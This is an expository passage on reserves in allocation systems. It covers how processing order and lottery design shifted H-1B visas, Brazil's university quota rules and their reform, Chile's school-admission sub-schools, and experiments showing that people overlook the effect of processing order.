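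Pathak and colleagues estimated the effect of each procedure on the average pool for fiscal years 2013 to 2017. The pool had 192,917 applicants, of whom 137,017 were general applicants and 55,900 had American advanced degrees. The researchers assumed that the lotteries were fair and that, under the older procedures, both groups' petitions arrived equally early. Simple arithmetic then gives the expected number of visas for the advanced-degree group.

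- If USCIS uses one ranking and fills the reserved visas first, the group gets 20,000 visas or its proportional share of all 85,000, whichever is larger. Its share is 85,000 × 55,900 / 192,917 = 24,630.
- If USCIS fills the reserved visas first but uses two lotteries, 20,000 members of the group get reserved visas. The other 35,900 compete with all the general applicants for the open ones. The group's total is 20,000 + 65,000 × 35,900 / 172,917 = 33,495.
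- If USCIS fills the open visas first, the group gets its proportional share of 65,000 and then 20,000 more. Its total is 65,000 × 55,900 / 192,917 + 20,000, or about 38,834, with one ranking or two.

Dividing these totals by the number of applicants gives each person's chance of a visa.

| Procedure | Visas for the advanced-degree group | Chance with an advanced degree | Chance for a general applicant |
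|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved visas first, one ranking | 24,630 | 44% | 44% |
| Reserved visas first, two lotteries | 33,495 | 60% | 38% |
| Open visas first | 38,834 | 69% | 34% |

If applicants had been given a single ranking and the reserved visas had been filled first, an American master's degree would not have improved anyone's chances. All these procedures meet the conditions that Pathak and colleagues draw from the Act, though the researchers say they are not giving a legal opinion.

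### Why the number of lotteries matters

Drawing a second lottery gives the advanced-degree group almost 9,000 more visas, without changing the size of the reserve or the order in which visas are awarded, because it removes the same random number bias found in Boston. With a single ranking, only 13 per cent of the 35,900 advanced-degree applicants who miss the reserved visas win an open one, compared with 44 per cent of general applicants. With a separate lottery, 38 per cent of both groups win.

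This effect underlies Theorem 2, in which Pathak and colleagues prove that adding a second ranking never lowers the group's total when the reserved visas are allocated first. They also prove in the theorem that, if the ranking for the open visas stays the same, every general applicant who wins a visa with two rankings would also have won a visa with one.

By Theorem 3, the two processing orders still set the ends of the permitted range when there are two rankings, but the second lottery makes the range much narrower by raising its lower end. For the average pool, reversing the order moves about 14,200 visas with one ranking and 5,339 with two.

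### The changes that few people noticed

By these estimates, the switch after fiscal year 2005 reduced the advanced-degree group's visas by about 14,200 a year, and the second lottery restored about 8,900. The 2019 reform added about 5,300, which brought the group back to the total it would have had under the first procedure. The three changes rank in the same order by size if one uses the larger share of advanced-degree applicants in the 2017 pool.

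Yet only the 2019 reform came with prominent announcements and a public debate about who would gain. Pathak and colleagues think that the officials who made the earlier changes were solving logistical problems and may not have realised how far they were shifting visas between the groups. Their main evidence is that the official notices do not discuss this effect. Officials could have understood it and kept quiet, but it would be odd for them to deliberately weaken a new reserve one year after Congress created it.

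The figures are estimates for a fixed pool, not counts of visas issued. They are based on applications from 2013–17, although the decisions were made in 2005 and 2008, and on the assumption that employers would have applied for the same people under every procedure. The dates when visas ran out suggest that the pool was different in the earlier years. For fiscal year 2006, the open visas ran out in August 2005 and the reserved ones in January 2006. People with advanced degrees were using the reserved visas first, so by the time any of them needed an open visa, none was left. The group therefore probably received 20,000 visas that year, not 24,630. The same happened in the next two years, with shorter gaps between the two dates. The estimates are more reliable for comparing procedures than for showing who received visas.

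### Extra entries for higher wages

Until 2024, a person could improve their odds by having several employers register them. In the selection for fiscal year 2024, 408,891 of the 758,994 eligible registrations were for people with more than one registration, according to EIG Law's *FY26 H-1B Cap Selection Numbers Released by USCIS*. USCIS then began counting each person once, and registrations for people with more than one fell to 47,314 for fiscal year 2025.

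Two years later, the agency brought back multiple entries, this time based on pay. DHS's *Weighted Selection Process for Registrants and Petitioners* (2025), in force since 27 February 2026, uses four official wage levels. USCIS enters a person once if the offered salary is at Level I, twice at Level II, three times at Level III and four times at Level IV. The levels depend on the occupation and the area, so the same salary may bring more entries in Mississippi than in New York. DHS wants to favour skilled and well-paid workers while leaving employers some chance at every wage level.

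The rule applies to the reserved visas too. Foley & Lardner's *Annual H-1B Registration Window Opens in March 2026 With New Selection Process* (2026) explains that USCIS enters a Level IV worker with an American advanced degree four times in the general pool and four times in the advanced-degree pool.

DHS projected a 15.29 per cent chance of selection at Level I, 30.58 at Level II, 45.87 at Level III and 61.16 at Level IV, compared with 29.59 per cent for everyone under the old lottery, National Law Review reports. These projections rise in exact proportion to the number of entries, which can only be an approximation, because a person's other entries have no effect once USCIS has drawn that person's name. If one entry in a single large pool has a 15.29 per cent chance of selection, four entries have about a 49 per cent chance, so DHS probably overstated the advantage of the top level.

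The theorems still apply because they hold for any ranking, including one from a weighted lottery. The estimates of 24,630, 33,495 and 38,834 no longer apply because they are based on every applicant having an equal chance in each draw they enter.

### The first results

In May 2026, USCIS announced that eligible registrations had fallen by 38.5 per cent, from 343,981 to 211,600, and that 71.5 per cent of the people selected had advanced degrees, the Miami Herald reported. The previous year's share was 57 per cent, according to *美国H-1B新政* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). According to the same article, Level I workers made up 17.7 per cent of those selected, and the overall selection rate was nearly 40 per cent. The previous year's rate was about 35 per cent, calculated by dividing EIG Law's count of selected registrations by the number of eligible ones.

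虎嗅网 also reports that clients of one law firm, Manifest Law, were selected at rates of 24.5 per cent at Level I, 50 per cent at Level II and almost 70 per cent at Level III. All three rates are well above the DHS projections, as expected when far fewer people apply. But one firm's clients may not be typical, and we can learn little about the weights from the share of Level I workers among the winners without knowing their share among all applicants.

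The effect of the weights is also hard to separate from that of a $100,000 fee that President Trump had imposed in September 2025 on many petitions for workers abroad. Even if the lottery had stayed the same, the fee would have reduced applications. It would also have raised the share of winners with American degrees, because foreign students already in the United States could generally avoid it. Whatever the causes, a drop of 38.5 per cent in one year is a reason not to treat the pool as fixed when policies change.

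Chowdhury (2026) reports in *H-1B FY2027* that by July USCIS had filled all 85,000 places and ruled out a second lottery. A March 2026 proposal would raise the lowest wage level from the 17th to the 34th percentile of local wages in an occupation. 虎嗅网 cites a University of Pennsylvania estimate that about 21 per cent of existing registrations would then fall below the minimum and could not enter the lottery.

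### Challenges in court

The main legal question is whether USCIS may use wages to choose among applicants without new legislation. In January 2021, DHS tried a stricter form of wage-based selection in *Modification of Registration Requirement for Petitioners Seeking To File Cap-Subject H-1B Petitions*. The rule would generally have selected everyone at the highest wage level before moving to the next, so Level I workers could have been excluded completely.

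Business groups and universities sued over the 2021 rule. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *First Amended Complaint, U.S. Chamber v. DHS* quoted the department's 2019 statement that selecting by salary "would require statutory changes". Plaintiffs in a second suit argued that the rule would harm start-ups, non-profits and rural businesses, according to the American Immigration Council's *Lawsuits Challenge Change to H-1B Lottery Selection*. USCIS never used the rule in a selection and was still choosing at random in 2025.

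Lawyers have raised the same objection to the weighted lottery. One of them, Chuck Kuck, says in Bloomberg Government's *Trump H-1B Lottery Proposal Tests Authority to Pick Visa Winners* that the statute doesn't authorize it. But nobody had sued by 10 March 2026, according to Biz Legal Services' *No Lawsuits Filed Against Weighted H-1B Lottery* (2026). The article cites a Forbes report that potential plaintiffs feared government retaliation.

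Judge Leo Sorokin ruled against the fee in June in a case brought by 20 states, according to CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*, but the court suspended the ruling during an appeal. On 30 September, Judge Gilliam blocked the fee in another case until the government consults the public, the Justice Action Center reports. DHS's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), proposed in August, would charge a separate fee of $103,265, on top of all other fees, for every petition that counts towards the 65,000 or the 20,000, including those for students already in the country.

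## Records from Brazil and Chile

Boston and the H-1B lottery each had a reserve for only one group, but applicants to Brazil's federal universities and to some Chilean schools can qualify for several reserves at once. For a decade, Brazil made its applicants choose one. Chile considers students for every reserve they qualify for, but the law does not specify the order.

### Brazil's five lists

In August 2012, Brazil's Congress reserved half the places in every federal university programme for students who had spent all three years of high school in public schools. At least half of these reserved places had to favour low-income students (Aygün and Bó, *College Admission with Multidimensional Privileges*, 2020). The share of reserved places for Black, brown (mixed-race) and Indigenous students also had to match their share of the state's population.

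That October, the Education Ministry implemented the law by dividing each programme's places among five lists. The table gives the ministry's formulas for a programme with *q* places in a state where these racial groups make up a proportion *r* of the population. Fractions are rounded up. The last column shows the results for *q* = 80 and *r* = 25 per cent.

| List | Places | Example |
|---|---|---|
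| Public school, low income, racial group | *qr*/4 | 5 |
| Public school, low income | *q*(1 − *r*)/4 | 15 |
| Public school, racial group | *qr*/4 | 5 |
| Public school | *q*(1 − *r*)/4 | 15 |
| Open | The rest | 40 |

The official notice for the 2023 admissions round, Diário Oficial da União's *Edital nº 2, de 26 de janeiro de 2023* (2023), still prohibited applicants from entering more than one list for the same programme. According to an Education Ministry booklet on gov.br, applicants who claimed a reserve competed only for reserved places. As a group, they could therefore never take more than the reserved half of a programme, however high their marks.

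Applicants could also choose not to claim a status they qualified for. Someone from a low-income Black family could enter any of the five lists, and the best choice depended on who else entered each one.

### When an extra claim hurts

Aygün and Bó give an example with eight places in a state where *r* is one half. Four places are open, and each reserved list has one place. Nine people apply, and the table lists them in order of exam mark.

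| Rank | Claims | Ministry's rule | Sixth applicant hides her race | Repaired rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | None | In | In | In |
| 5 | Public school, low income, racial group | In | In | In |
| 6 | Public school, low income, racial group | Out | In | In |
| 7 | Public school, low income | In | Out | In |
| 8 | Public school, racial group | In | In | In |
| 9 | Public school | In | In | Out |

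Under the ministry's rule, the sixth applicant competes on the list that requires all three claims and loses to the fifth applicant. Three people with lower marks and fewer claims than her get in. If she did not declare her race, she would move to the low-income list and beat the seventh applicant. India's 1995 procedure imposed the same kind of penalty for declaring a group.

The ministry's rule would have worked well if applicants with more claims had always scored lower. The sixth applicant would then have gained nothing by moving to a list with fewer requirements, because everyone on it would have outscored her.

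Aygün and Bó's proposed fix lets people compete for every list whose requirements they meet, even if they have further claims. A place on the low-income list, for instance, goes to the highest scorer among all low-income public-school applicants, whatever their race. If none is left, applicants with fewer or different claims can take the place. They prove that under this rule nobody can gain by hiding a claim, and nobody loses to a lower scorer unless the lower scorer has a claim they lack. They leave the processing order to policymakers. In the example, every order gives the result in the last column.

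The repair hurts the ninth applicant, who was the only applicant on the last list under the ministry's rule. Aygün and Bó prove that some harm of this kind is unavoidable, because when an applicant with more claims outscores someone with fewer, a rule may be unable both to fill each list with people who have exactly that list's claims and to avoid unfair rejections. They argue that the law's purpose was to help disadvantaged students, not to produce an exact mix of combinations of claims. The repaired rule still serves that purpose, because the person who takes the ninth applicant's place also attended a public school and has two more disadvantages.

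### Cutoffs in 3,187 programmes

To find out how often this problem might arise, Aygün and Bó obtained the 2013 cutoffs for 3,187 programmes in Sisu, the national admissions system. A cutoff is the mark of the last person admitted through a list. If a reserved list has a higher cutoff than the open one, an applicant with a mark between the two would lose a place by claiming the reserve.

| List | Average cutoff | Programmes where it exceeded the open cutoff | Average excess |
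|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 666 | | |
| Public school | 652 | 384 | 13 |
| Public school, low income | 639 | 181 | 12 |
| Public school, racial group | 635 | 79 | 13 |
| Public school, low income, racial group | 628 | 51 | 9 |

On average, then, the reserves did make admission easier. But the order of the cutoffs was often wrong within the reserves as well. In 935 programmes, low-income applicants from the racial groups faced a higher cutoff than applicants from those groups on the list without an income requirement. Counting every such comparison, 1,730 programmes (54 per cent) had at least one list with a higher cutoff than a list that required fewer claims. (The paper's abstract and Bó, in AEA's *Affirmative action’s unintended consequences* (2021), put the share at more than 49 per cent.)

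Competition seems to have caused much of this. For economics at the Federal University of São Paulo, 111 people applied for each place on the low-income list, compared with 42 for each open place. The low-income cutoff was 733, and the open cutoff was 719.

Aygün and Bó had no marks for rejected applicants, so they could not tell from the cutoffs how many people lost places. With almost 14 candidates per place across the system, some applicants very likely had marks in the gaps between cutoffs. Some gaps may also have arisen by chance because so few places were reserved. Universities could reserve as little as 12.5 per cent of their places in 2013, so a programme with 40 places might have had only about five to divide among four lists, and a single strong applicant could then determine a cutoff.

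Aygün and Bó expected the problem to become less common, but not disappear, as the reserves grew to 50 per cent. An amendment published by Brazil's Senate later cited a *Folha de São Paulo* report that reserve applicants had higher cutoffs than other applicants in a quarter of Sisu courses.

Bó and Senkevics (2023), in *Proposal to change the rules for the occupation of quotas*, tested an alternative rule on admissions data from the first half of 2019. The new rule eliminated unfair rejections and any advantage from hiding a claim to a reserved place. It hardly changed the proportions of low-income, Black, brown and Indigenous students, the average mark, or the number of people admitted to their first choice. On this evidence, the old procedure's main fault was choosing the wrong individuals from each group, rather than too few.

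### Open places first

Congress changed the procedure in 2023. The amended law, Planalto's *Lei nº 12.711* (2012), requires applicants to compete for the open places first. The Ministério da Educação revised its own rules in *Portaria nº 2.027, de 16 de novembro de 2023* (2023). Sisu applicants who don't get an open place now compete for the reserves that fit their profiles, according to O Mundo Diplomático's *Universidades do Nordeste tem 45 das vagas do Sisu 2024* (2024).

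Brazil's reserve thus became an over-and-above reserve, and a claim can no longer keep an applicant out of the open competition.

The order among the reserves still matters, and there are now more of them. The table of categories in *Anexo O* (2025), from IFPE, a federal institute in Pernambuco, has four lists for low-income students and four without an income requirement. Each set has one list for Black, brown and Indigenous students, one for disabled students, one for quilombolas (members of communities descended from people who escaped slavery), and one for other public-school students. A low-income Black student may fit four of the eight lists.

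The institute also specifies where unfilled places go. An unfilled place for low-income disabled students goes first to low-income Black, brown and Indigenous students, then to low-income quilombolas, and then to other low-income public-school students. The institute next tries the lists without an income requirement and its own reserve for rural students. The place becomes open only if none of these fills it.

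### Admissions since 2024

The ministry reported early results in *Acesso e Permanência na Educação Superior*, a set of slides held by the Senate (Senado Federal). It estimated that 9,223 people who took reserved places in 2023 had high enough marks for open ones. Each of them used a reserved place that could have gone to another member of the group. Fewer than 9,223 would probably have moved to open places, because their arrival in the open competition would have raised its cutoffs.

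Under the new procedure, 11,806 reserve applicants won open places in 2024 and 26,515 in 2025. An infographic on gov.br (2025) gives the same figures. The slides have two totals for open places in 2025, one for admissions and one apparently for places taken up, so these applicants made up either 21 or 39 per cent of the people in open places.

The new order applied in both years, so it does not explain why the number more than doubled. Jornal Panorama Minas reports that the total number of applicants rose by only 3 per cent. More people may have claimed their reserves once they realised that they could do so and still win an open place. A student who would have won an open place in 2023 by not claiming a reserve is now included in the figure, although the reform did not change her result. Not all of the 26,515 therefore got in because of the new law.

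The slides also list legal rules that the old software did not apply. It did not guarantee at least one reserved place in each programme, and it did not round fractions up when dividing places between groups. It considered disabled people for a reserve only if they were also Black, brown or Indigenous. It opened unfilled reserved places to everyone without first offering them to other groups with reserves.

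The ministry made this list while criticising earlier governments, and it had an interest in making the old system look bad. But it could at least count the effects of the last fault. In 2025, 17,337 people got in because Sisu moved unfilled places between lists during the main selection round. The share of all places filled in that round rose from 91 to 97 per cent.

In 2026 it reached 99 per cent, according to Agência Minas. Universities admitted 129,386 people through open places and 124,064 through the law's reserves. The second number doesn't include everyone admitted from the reserved groups, because some of them now hold open places.

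### Chile's two reserves

Chile's national school admissions system, the Sistema de Admisión Escolar, uses deferred acceptance to fill places in publicly funded schools. When a school has too many applicants, siblings of its students come first, followed by disadvantaged students, up to a target of 15 per cent. The school counts the disadvantaged students it already has toward this target and reserves places only for the shortfall.

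*Rules, Choice, and Chance* (2026) classifies 69 per cent of the 124,492 high-school applicants in 2024–25 as disadvantaged and 23 per cent as high-performing. A 15 per cent target therefore probably matters mainly at schools that attract unusually few disadvantaged students.

Under the permanent rules, some academically demanding schools can also reserve 30 per cent of their vacancies for high achievers. During a transition period, they could instead keep their existing selection procedures for a share of vacancies that fell in stages from 85 to 30 per cent.

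The two reserves rank people differently because they have different purposes. A lottery breaks ties among students with the same priority for the disadvantaged reserve. Schools in the transition period used their own academic rankings for the academic reserve, so the student a school ranked first academically could have the worst lottery number.

### How a student passes through the sub-schools

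The designers of Chile's system handled the two rankings by dividing each grade at a school into sub-schools, each with its own ranking. Every grade has one for regular places, plus one for each reserve and one for students with special educational needs where those places exist. A student who applies to the school goes through its sub-schools in a set order until one accepts her or all reject her.

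Leaving special-needs places aside, new students try the academic sub-school first. Disadvantaged students then try the disadvantaged sub-school before the regular one. Most other students follow the same order, so they can also occupy places in the disadvantaged sub-school, although they rank below disadvantaged students there. Siblings who are not disadvantaged try the regular places first. Students already enrolled at the school have a separate order that protects their places.

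Suppose a school has one place in its academic reserve and one in its reserve for disadvantaged students. Ana qualifies for both reserves, and Bruno only for the academic one. Ana takes the academic place. Bruno is then considered for the disadvantaged place and gets it because no other disadvantaged student has applied. Only Ana holds a place reserved for students like her. If she and Bruno swapped places, both would hold places they qualify for, and the school would still admit the same two students.

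### Nine years rebuilt from public data

Doğan and colleagues looked for such failures by rebuilding the system from public data for 2017 to 2025. Their program reproduced all 3,795,168 published results, including those of applicants who received no place.

They then examined all 127 cases in which a grade at a school had places in both reserves in a given year. In 121 of them, no single ranking could have matched both reserves' rankings. About 35 per cent of the applicants who qualified for at least one reserve qualified for both.

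For each case, Doğan and colleagues calculated how many more reserved places eligible students could have filled. They allowed the school to move students between kinds of place and admit eligible students it had rejected, but not to remove siblings, returning students or holders of special-needs places. They repeated the calculation with the two reserves in the opposite order.

| | Actual order | Reverse order |
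|---|---|---|
| Cases that did not use the reserves fully | 25 | 104 |
| Total shortfall in places | 285 | 962 |
| Shortfall in cases where no rejected student had a claim | 264 | 371 |
| Rejected students with a claim | 63 | 10,817 |

A rejected student has a claim if the school could use more reserved places by admitting her and rearranging the others. Many students can have a claim to the same place, so the last row is not the number of places the school could have given them.

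Under the actual order, more than nine-tenths of the shortfall arose where no rejected student had a claim. Most of it was therefore like the example of Ana and Bruno, in which the school has admitted people who could fill both reserves but counts them under the wrong ones. Correcting the labels would improve the official count without changing anyone's school.

The reverse order was worse because it kept more eligible students out. Suppose Ana takes the disadvantaged place first. Carla, who is disadvantaged but not a high achiever, then loses the academic place to Diego, who qualifies for neither reserve but ranks above her in that sub-school. If the school moved Ana to the academic place, it could admit Carla through the disadvantaged reserve. Cases with claims like Carla's accounted for 591 of the 962 places. However, the comparison also reversed the order for students already enrolled,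 so it does not isolate the effect of the order for new students.

The problem is now much smaller than in 2019, when the number of cases peaked at 35. Since 2023, only three grades at one school have had both reserves. None of the three had a shortfall under the actual order, but all of them would have had one every year under the reverse order.

### What an exact match leaves unknown

Chile's public data show which school each student got but not which kind of place. The rebuilt program reproduced nearly 3.8 million results, which is strong evidence that it follows the official rules on admission. This is weaker evidence about the sub-schools, because two programs could admit the same students but put them in different kinds of place. For example, the school admits Ana and Bruno whichever reserve each of them uses.

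This uncertainty matters most for the 264 places, since that part of the shortfall depends on how the school labelled students it had admitted. A file of the official labels would resolve it. Doğan and colleagues state that these findings depend on their reconstruction. They also had to choose some conventions themselves, such as using applicants' identification numbers in place of the 11,032 lottery numbers missing from the 2017 records.

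Another reconstruction, *Justifiable Priority Violations* (2026), avoids part of the problem by comparing mechanisms only on ordinary places with sufficient public data. This makes the comparison easier to check but covers less of the system.

Like the Boston reruns, the reruns under different rules also assume that families would have submitted the same lists. That assumption is less certain for families applying for several children together, because Chile's procedure for joint applications can reward strategic lists.

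### Filling the reserves without sub-schools

Doğan and colleagues also tested a replacement based on their classify-and-rank rule, which commits a student to a reserve only if the school can still fill as many reserved places as possible. They added protections for returning students and for special-needs places. If siblings would otherwise be rejected, the school releases just enough of the places reserved for disadvantaged students to admit those siblings.

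With the academic reserve first, the replacement removed the entire shortfall and changed only 89 of the 3,795,168 results. In 47 of these, the student got a school she had ranked higher, and in 42 she did worse. The number of reserved places with eligible holders rose from 15,105 to 15,386, out of 16,802. Most of the improvement came from moving students between kinds of place, so few students changed schools. The total number of students with a place fell by three.

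With the disadvantaged reserve first, the replacement also removed the shortfall but changed 1,262 results. An authority that uses this mechanism can therefore choose the order based on who should benefit, without worrying that one order will waste more reserved places.

### Who gains from a change of order

The two versions of the replacement gave different places to 1,185 students, about 2 per cent of the applicants who had listed a school and grade with both reserves. Another 1,774 got the same place in both versions but under a different label. Doğan and colleagues used the students' lists to work out which version each of the 1,185 would prefer.

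| Student qualifies as | Prefer academic reserve first | Prefer disadvantaged reserve first |
|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged only | 247 | 57 |
| High-achieving only | 60 | 272 |
| Both | 205 | 183 |
| Neither | 79 | 82 |

The totals are almost equal, at 591 and 594, but more than 81 per cent of the students who qualified for only one reserve did better when the other reserve came first. This fits the theorem that Doğan and colleagues proved for a single school. Students who qualified for neither reserve could still gain or lose when another student's move opened or closed a place.

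Of the affected disadvantaged students, including those who were also high achievers, 452 did better when the academic reserve came first and 240 did better when their own reserve came first.

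## Experiments on how people understand reserves

The records from Boston and the H-1B lottery suggest that people affected by a reserve can overlook its processing order for years, but the records cannot show what those people believed. In *Reversing Reserves* (2020; final version in *Management Science*, 2023), Pathak, Rees-Jones and Sönmez tested people's understanding directly by paying them to choose the reserve that would help them most.

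### A choice between two reserves

The participants were 1,013 members of the Understanding America Study, an online panel of American households. They imagined applying for a work visa or a place at an elite high school. In the school version, 100 Blue and 100 Green students competed for 100 places, and a lottery ranked them. The school wanted to admit more students of one colour, and every participant imagined being a student of that colour. The researchers used colours so that opinions about race or sex would not influence the answers.

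Each participant made six choices between saving the last places for the group and saving the first places, with different numbers of places each time. The computer then picked one of the six choices, ran the lottery under the policy the participant had chosen, and paid her $5 if she got in.

One possible choice was between reserving the last 40 places and reserving the first 45. For a Blue participant, the expected results are roughly as follows.

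| | Last 40 places reserved | First 45 places reserved |
|---|---|---|
| Blue students in reserved places | 40 | 45 |
| Blue students in open places | 30 of 60 | 5 of 55 |
| Blue students admitted | 70 | 50 |

The smaller reserve gives her a 70 per cent chance of admission. The larger one gives her about 50 per cent, the same as no reserve. The school would have to reserve more than 70 places at the start to give her a better chance than 40 reserved at the end.

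### Inferring the rule from jumps in the answers

Each person gave only six answers, too few to identify their decision rule, so Pathak and colleagues estimated how common each rule was across all 6,078 choices. When the alternative is 40 places saved last, someone who fully understands the effect of the order switches to the reserves-first policy once it has more than 70 places, while someone who thinks the order is irrelevant switches once it has more than 40. The researchers therefore drew the number of places saved first at random, mostly from values within five of 40 or 70.

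If people use a rule in 40 per cent of their choices, the share choosing the reserves-first policy should jump by 40 percentage points where that rule switches. This holds as long as the effects of the other rules change only gradually around that point.

| How people chose | Estimated share of choices |
|---|---|
| Larger reserve, whatever the order | 40% (standard error 2 points) |
| Exactly the better policy | 3% (standard error 2 points) |
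| Switching within five places of the correct point | At most 7% |
| Allowing for the order but underestimating its effect | At most 20% |

Other statistical methods gave 36 to 39 per cent for the first figure, and most gave a second figure that was not distinguishable from zero. The last two rows are upper limits from 95 per cent confidence intervals. The limit in the last row assumes that adding places to the reserves-first policy never makes anyone less likely to choose it.

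The 40 per cent is a share of choices rather than people, because one person may use different rules at different times. Many choices fit neither rule. When the reserves-first policy had slightly fewer places than the other, about a quarter of the answers favoured it, although it was worse in both size and order. Some of these answers may have been guesses, and others may reflect a belief that it is better to be served first.

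The small payoffs make the very low figure for full understanding less surprising. Saving the first 71 places instead of the last 40 raises a participant's chance of admission by only one percentage point, which was worth less than a cent because each choice had a one-in-six chance of counting. Someone who understood the order well therefore had little reason to work out the exact switching point. Choosing 45 places saved first over 40 saved last was a more serious mistake, though it cost only about 17 cents on average. Two earlier pilots with lower payments gave similar results, but no version had stakes comparable to a real school place.

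### Why better-educated people erred more often

Before choosing, participants read a description of both stages of each policy and answered four questions about who would get the first and last places. They earned $1 if all four answers were right and saw corrections to any mistakes. Yet people who did best on these questions were more likely to ignore the order when choosing a policy. So were people with more education and those with higher scores on separate cognitive tests.

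Most experiments on matching find the opposite, that people who score lower on such tests make more mistakes. Pathak and colleagues explain the difference by noting that choosing the larger reserve is almost the right rule. A person who applies it has to understand that reserved places help her group, and she misses only one step.

That step is to notice that filling the reserved places first removes the group's best lottery numbers from the open competition. The researchers cite an experiment by the economist Benjamin Enke, in which people tended to treat a selected sample as if it were representative. Experience may not correct the error, since most people rarely encounter a reserve. Someone who is sure that the order doesn't matter may also fail to notice its effect when the results arrive.

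### Reserves in laboratory school markets

In other experiments, participants act as applicants in a system chosen for them. Klijn, Pais and Vorsatz (2014), in *Affirmative Action through Minority Reserves*, recruited 175 undergraduates to play four majority and two minority students applying to three schools with two places each. They tested deferred acceptance and top trading cycles, the mechanism based on trading priorities, each with and without one reserved place per school. Participants earned €12 for getting their first choice, €9 for their second and €6 for their third, plus €3 for taking part.

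No applicant could gain by misreporting under any of the four mechanisms. If everyone had listed their schools truthfully, everyone would have got their first choice, with or without the reserve. Most participants did not list them truthfully. The table gives the results for deferred acceptance, and the expected earnings include the €3.

| | No reserve | One reserved place per school |
|---|---|---|
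| Truthful lists, all roles | 39% | 39% |
| Truthful lists, first minority student | 44% | 76% |
| Truthful lists, second minority student | 37% | 44% |
| Earnings, minority students | €11.99 | €13.23 |
| Earnings, majority students | €12.10 | €11.79 |

Both minority students wanted the same school most, and it ranked the first student above the second. The reserve therefore guaranteed the first student a place there if she put it at the top of her list. She did not need to understand the algorithm or guess what others would do, which probably explains why truthful reporting rose so much in this role. The second student could still lose the reserved place to the first, and the change in her reporting was not statistically significant. Most of the minority group's gain went to the first student.

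Majority students did slightly worse on average because of the lists that participants submitted, although the reserve need not have made them worse off. Under top trading cycles, the reserve helped minority students only slightly, and truthful reporting fell from 48 to 34 per cent.

The reserve's effect on fairness depends on which complaints one counts. Under deferred acceptance, the share of outcomes in which nobody could complain about losing a place to a lower-ranked student fell from 35 to 13 per cent. If one ignores complaints about places that the reserve entitled a minority student to take, the share fell only from 39 to 36 per cent. The published version, *Affirmative action through minority reserves* (Klijn, Pais and Vorsatz, 2016), describes the reserves as good for stability but "quite disappointing in terms of efficiency". The claim about stability fits top trading cycles better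 than deferred acceptance.

Kawagoe, Matsubae and Takizawa (2018), in *The Skipping-down strategy and stability in school choice problems with affirmative action*, compared reserves with caps on majority students under deferred acceptance. Average payoffs were higher with reserves, as the theorems predict. But fewer than 60 per cent of participants ranked schools truthfully, and more students had justified envy with reserves than with caps. Many participants moved a school up their list because they had high priority there. This strategy can be an equilibrium in some markets with caps, meaning that nobody gains by changing their list alone, but it cannot be one with reserves. Fewer outcomes are also stable with reserves, and for both reasons the strategy is more likely to produce an unfair result there.

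It is less clear whether reserves helped minority participants in that experiment. Klijn and colleagues, who discuss an earlier version of the study, say the reserves did not necessarily benefit these participants, because they did not always report their preferences more truthfully than under ordinary deferred acceptance. The laboratory evidence that reserves help minority participants therefore comes mainly from one role in one small market.

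### A quota that hurt the people it favoured

Misunderstanding can also make a reserve harm the people it is meant to help. *Implementing quotas in university admissions* (Braun, Dwenger and colleagues, 2012) studied Germany's central admissions system for medicine and related subjects, which then reserved 20 per cent of places for applicants with top school grades. The system filled these places first, and anyone who received one could not compete for the regular places later.

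Suppose a top-grade applicant prefers Munich to Berlin but lists both for the first stage. Munich's reserved places go to people with better grades, so she gets Berlin and her application ends. If she had listed only Munich, she could have entered the second stage and might have won a regular place in Munich. The admissions office warned applicants that a shorter list could be better.

Braun and colleagues compared a simplified version of this procedure with a form of deferred acceptance that fills all the places together and needs only one list. Participants who understood the strategy would have reached the same outcome under both. In practice, the top-grade students did significantly worse under the German procedure because they often accepted a poor match early. The gap narrowed as they gained experience but did not disappear.

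More recent school-choice experiments have not included reserves. *School Choice with Appeals* (2026) had participants answer comprehension questions and then play ten rounds, and *Experimental School Choice with Parents* (2026) used parents as participants.

### Agreeing on a percentage

A reserve is often a compromise between people who want to follow the ranking and people who want to help a group. Suppose the two sides settle on 30 reserved places at the school in the panel experiment. The school will admit about 50 Blue students if it fills those places first, the same as without a reserve, and about 65 if it fills them last. If one side expects 50 and the other expects 65, they have agreed on the number of reserved places but not on how much to help the group.

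The two sides might also be making the same mistake. If neither thinks the order matters, they may expect the same result and get a different one from the software. The panel experiment provides more evidence for this shared error than for a hidden disagreement.

People can delegate a decision only if they know there is one to make. Someone who considers the order a technicality has therefore not knowingly let an official choose between 50 and 65 places for the group. One objection is that people often consent to a procedure without knowing its results. This is true of some compromises, where a legislature sets a percentage and deliberately leaves the details to officials, or where an ambiguous number is the only thing both sides can accept.

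The experiment cannot show that any real compromise failed in this way. Pathak and colleagues did not ask participants how many Blue students they expected each policy to admit, and nobody had to negotiate with the other group. Boston provides better evidence, because supporters of neighbourhood schools there were upset to learn how little their half of the seats had achieved.

The misunderstanding also gives officials a bad incentive. Pathak and colleagues imagine an organiser who wants credit for helping a group without really helping it. The organiser can reserve 30 per cent of places and fill them first, even though reserving 5 per cent and filling them last would often help the group more. The school in the experiment would admit about 50 Blue students with the larger reserve and 52 or 53 with the smaller one. An honest official who proposed the smaller reserve might lose support for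 seeming less generous.

Experts can also leave out the processing order. In October 2020, the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine proposed reserving 10 per cent of Covid-19 vaccines for disadvantaged communities. Their report did not specify the order in which to process the reserve, although this could determine whether the reserve had much effect.

### Whether explanation would help

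These findings may not apply to advocates and officials, who, unlike participants in an eight-minute survey, can study the rule or ask someone to simulate the results. None of these experiments tested whether studying the rule or seeing simulated results helps people choose between reserves. Participants in the panel study learned how each policy worked, but not how many Blue students it would admit, and they saw no results until they had made all six choices.

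Evidence from matching without reserves is mixed. Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018), in *An Experimental Investigation of Preference Misrepresentation in the Residency Match*, tested 1,714 medical students who had just used a real matching system and had received considerable training and advice about it. Even so, 23 per cent submitted a false ranking in a similar task. These students earned $18.20 on average, while those who ranked truthfully earned $22.80, though some of this gap may reflect the test scores the experiment assigned to them.

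Hermstrüwer (2019) had more success in *Transparency and Fairness in School Choice Mechanisms*. He gave some participants a description of how the mechanism works, others information about their best strategy, and others both. Under deferred acceptance, the information about strategy increased truthful reporting and stability, with or without the description. This suggests that people may benefit more from learning what a rule means for them than from learning its steps.

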